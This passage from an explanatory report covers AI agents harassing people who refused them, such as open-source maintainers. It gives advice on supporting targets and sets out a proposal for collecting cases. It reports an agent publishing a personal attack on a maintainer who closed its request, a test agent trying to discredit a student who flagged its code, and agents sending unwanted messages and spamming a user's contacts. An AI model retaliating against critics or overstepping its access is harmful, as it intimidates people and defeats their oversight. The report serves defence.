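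The target shouldn't have to do all this alone. A friend or colleague can save the evidence and read new posts so that the target doesn't have to keep looking at them. The *Online Harassment Field Manual* from PEN America, a writers' organisation, gives similar advice. Another maintainer can take over the pull request, lock the discussion and deal with the platform. The project can publish a short statement that the decision was its own, which is true and likely to take some attention off the person who closed the request. It could also use a shared account to close agents' requests from the start. The target should also tell their employer about the accusation before the employer finds it in a search.

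A volunteer running a small project may have no colleagues to share the work. Foundations that support open-source software could help most here by giving the volunteer someone to call and paying for an hour of legal advice. This would cost the foundations little while such attacks remain rare.

### The search for other cases

On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's post and publicly asked for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He also asked whether anyone was collecting such cases. He expects both deliberate and unintentional ones to become more common.

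There appears to be only one publicly documented case of an agent outside a test publishing a personal attack on someone who had refused it. The closest other case is the UK government test, where an agent tried to discredit the student who had warned about its code. AI Village's agents sent unwanted messages, and the OpenClaw agent spammed its user's contacts, but these were nuisances and neither followed a refusal.

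The shortage of cases may mean that such attacks are very rare or that people do not recognise them. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but a target who receives abuse from an ordinary-looking account will probably assume that a person wrote it. A useful collection would therefore record how each reporter knew that an agent was involved, what the target had refused, and whether anyone had told the agent to respond that way. Without a record of those instructions, the collection would mix cases where agents attacked someone unprompted with cases where people used agents to harass.
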